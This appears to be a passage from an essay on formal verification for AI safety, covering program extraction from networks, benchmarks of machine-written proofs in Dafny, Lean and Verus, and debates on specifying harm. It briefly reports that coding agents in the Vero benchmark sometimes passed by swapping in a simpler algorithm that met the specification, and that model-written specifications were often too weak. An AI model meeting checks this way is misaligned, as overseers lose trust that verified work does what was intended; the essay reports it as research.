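It is easy to prove that this program never returns a number marked private. The proof holds for every possible directory, so adding another million people wouldn't make it longer. Some properties, such as "no listed number starts with 999", depend on the entries, but a computer can check a million entries in under a second. No proof can show that the numbers are correct, because that depends on the world outside the program.

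The reply works here because the procedure limits what the data can do. A language model also combines a short procedure with a large table. GPT-2, for example, can be run with a few hundred lines of code and 124 million weights. But those weights determine almost everything the model does, so hardly any useful safety property holds for every possible set of weights. Moving complexity from the program into a table makes verification easier only if the table holds facts that the program looks up, rather than encoding a second program.

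A network also doesn't store its facts separately from the rest of its computation, so an extraction method has to find the boundary between them. D-RASP does this in part, but in many of its programs most of the complexity remains in tables of numbers.

### One task at a time

Another reply is that one can extract a program for a single task and ignore everything else the network has learned, so the program needs only the information relevant to that task. The evidence so far fits this. Somani's verified circuit for closing quotation marks has three connections, and Claude wrote short programs that partly describe single attention heads. Huang and colleagues also found short programs for many of the small transformers that handle longer inputs than they were trained on, which suggests that networks that learn a general rule often learn it in a form that can be extracted.

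Many safety properties are difficult to prove because they concern everything a system does. A proof that a model closes quotation marks correctly doesn't limit what the model writes between them. Proving that a model never reveals a password requires considering every part of the model that could affect its output.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to verify a whole system by dividing it into parts and finding a separate proof for each. If each added symbol doubles the number of possible proofs, a search for one proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two separate searches for proofs of 20 symbols have about 2 million in total. This reduction requires parts that interact in only a few known ways.

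A reader of Filan's proposal doubted that trained networks have such parts. He expected a highly capable network to be spaghetti code, with too many modules and interactions for any team to understand. A thousand modules could have up to 499,500 pairwise interactions. Filan hoped to avoid this by rewarding networks during training for some simple quantity that makes them understandable. The reader had anticipated this and warned that training for both capability and understandability might be much harder, or even impossible. Cranmer and colleagues' results are mixed on this point, since their simplicity penalty produced readable messages for some physical forces but not for others.

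### Long programs with machine-written proofs

A program doesn't have to be readable if a machine can write the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people need to trust only the proof checker, which can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath system. On this view, a 73,000-line program is acceptable, and the question is how well machines can prove things about long programs.

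In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that the code meets them, a task they call vericoding. The tasks were in Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) later set one set of 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

| Share of tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
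|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Vericoding, at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri | 40% | 25% | 8% |

No single model achieved the 2025 paper's headline figures, which are those in the second row. Most of the paper's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success rates fell as solutions got longer. One task is to add two numbers given as lists of bits, as the extracted adder does, but for lists of any length. It belongs to a group of 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers, of which the best single model solved 26% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 3% in Verus.

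Models do better when they are given the program, which is closer to the situation after extraction. DafnyBench takes working programs, removes the hints that Dafny needs to verify them, and tests whether a model can restore those hints. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that the benchmark tests local repairs to proofs, not the harder work of building proofs across a whole project. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of VeruSAGE, a set of 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects.

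Larger projects remain difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 43 multi-module projects with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had to write all the code and prove every specification in Lean. The best agent completed 27 projects, and every agent tested failed on the same ten. The hardest specifications described how modules work together. Agents tended to work on these one at a time instead of first building a library of shared intermediate results. They also sometimes succeeded by replacing an awkward algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. That would be fine if the program only needed certain proven properties, but a program meant to describe a network also has to keep behaving like the network.

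People still have a role in the largest proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, 2026) describes a workflow for large Dafny programs that combines a language model with testing and human supervision.

The newest results suggest that writing the specification may be harder than meeting it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports from Python projects. About a quarter of the fixes that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of bugs it fixed from 85% to 95%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Bursuc and colleagues found a related problem in a sample of successful solutions, where about 9% of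 the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

SWE-Proof also shows that these proofs usually cover little of a large program. The average fix changes two functions and 14 lines. Ma and colleagues assume certain properties of the unchanged code that a fix calls, and they test these properties on many inputs but don't prove them.

These benchmarks are encouraging for proofs about a few hundred lines of code, and progress has been fast. They don't yet show that a machine could prove much about a long program extracted from a network. Such a program may have thousands of interacting rules, and no programmer had a reason to think it was correct.

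### Can anyone specify harm?

Even a short program and a perfect prover wouldn't be enough to verify a property such as "does no harm". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI is likely to help with writing proofs but sees little sign that it will soon solve the problems of specification and modelling. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

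Dickson also gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults. That didn't prove the landing would succeed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. A proof about a physical machine applies to its design, so someone still has to establish that the actual machine was built that way. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder position. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

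Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is hard to define and that models of the world will contain errors, so they include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 10,000. The formula is sound, but ε has to come from measurement or judgement, so the result is closer to the estimates Dickson recommends than to a proof of safety.

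For human behaviour, they suggest a model that allows every action within some range, without predicting which one a person will take. A car could treat a pedestrian as able to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second and drive so that it can always stop in time. The proof then covers every pedestrian who stays within that speed, but the car has to drive more slowly. The method is much less useful for a chatbot. If its readers might do anything with an answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the chatbot could say very little.

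Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI's own network. People would then face the original problem of extracting and checking it before they could rely on a proof that uses it.

Their better answer is to start with narrower properties. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. A published comment on Dickson's essay defends proposals of this kind and argues that he attacks a more ambitious version than the one proposed. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise recommend beginning with properties such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials". Such guarantees would be valuable, but the one for the synthesiser wouldn't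 stop someone from making a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

### What would count as evidence

No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for every output. A successful extraction sets an upper limit on that length, but a failed one doesn't show that no short program exists. The counting argument sets a lower limit only when researchers know how much random information a network has stored.

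Tegmark and Omohundro propose a benchmark of networks trained on the outputs of known, verified algorithms, such as a sorting program. Researchers could use it to test whether procedure and knowledge can be separated by also making each network memorise 100,000 random bits. If extraction kept returning a short sorting procedure and a table of about 100,000 bits as the networks grew, that would be evidence that they can. If the extracted procedure kept getting longer although the task stayed the same, and different extraction methods agreed on this, that would be evidence that they can't. A good result would still leave open whether abilities that nobody can already write as a program, such as recognising faces, separate in the same way.

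The most informative test of machine-written proofs would use long extracted programs, with specifications written by someone other than the prover. Steady success as the programs grow would make their length much less important. If provers improved on short functions but kept failing on properties that span many modules, that would count against the proponents.

Dickson says no physical system today comes with the kind of guarantee the proponents want. A fair test would be to build a DNA synthesiser with a proof and see whether skilled attackers with access to the machine could make it produce a listed sequence. If they succeeded by heating a chip or fooling a sensor that the proof assumed was reliable, that would support Dickson's view that the model of the world is the weak point.
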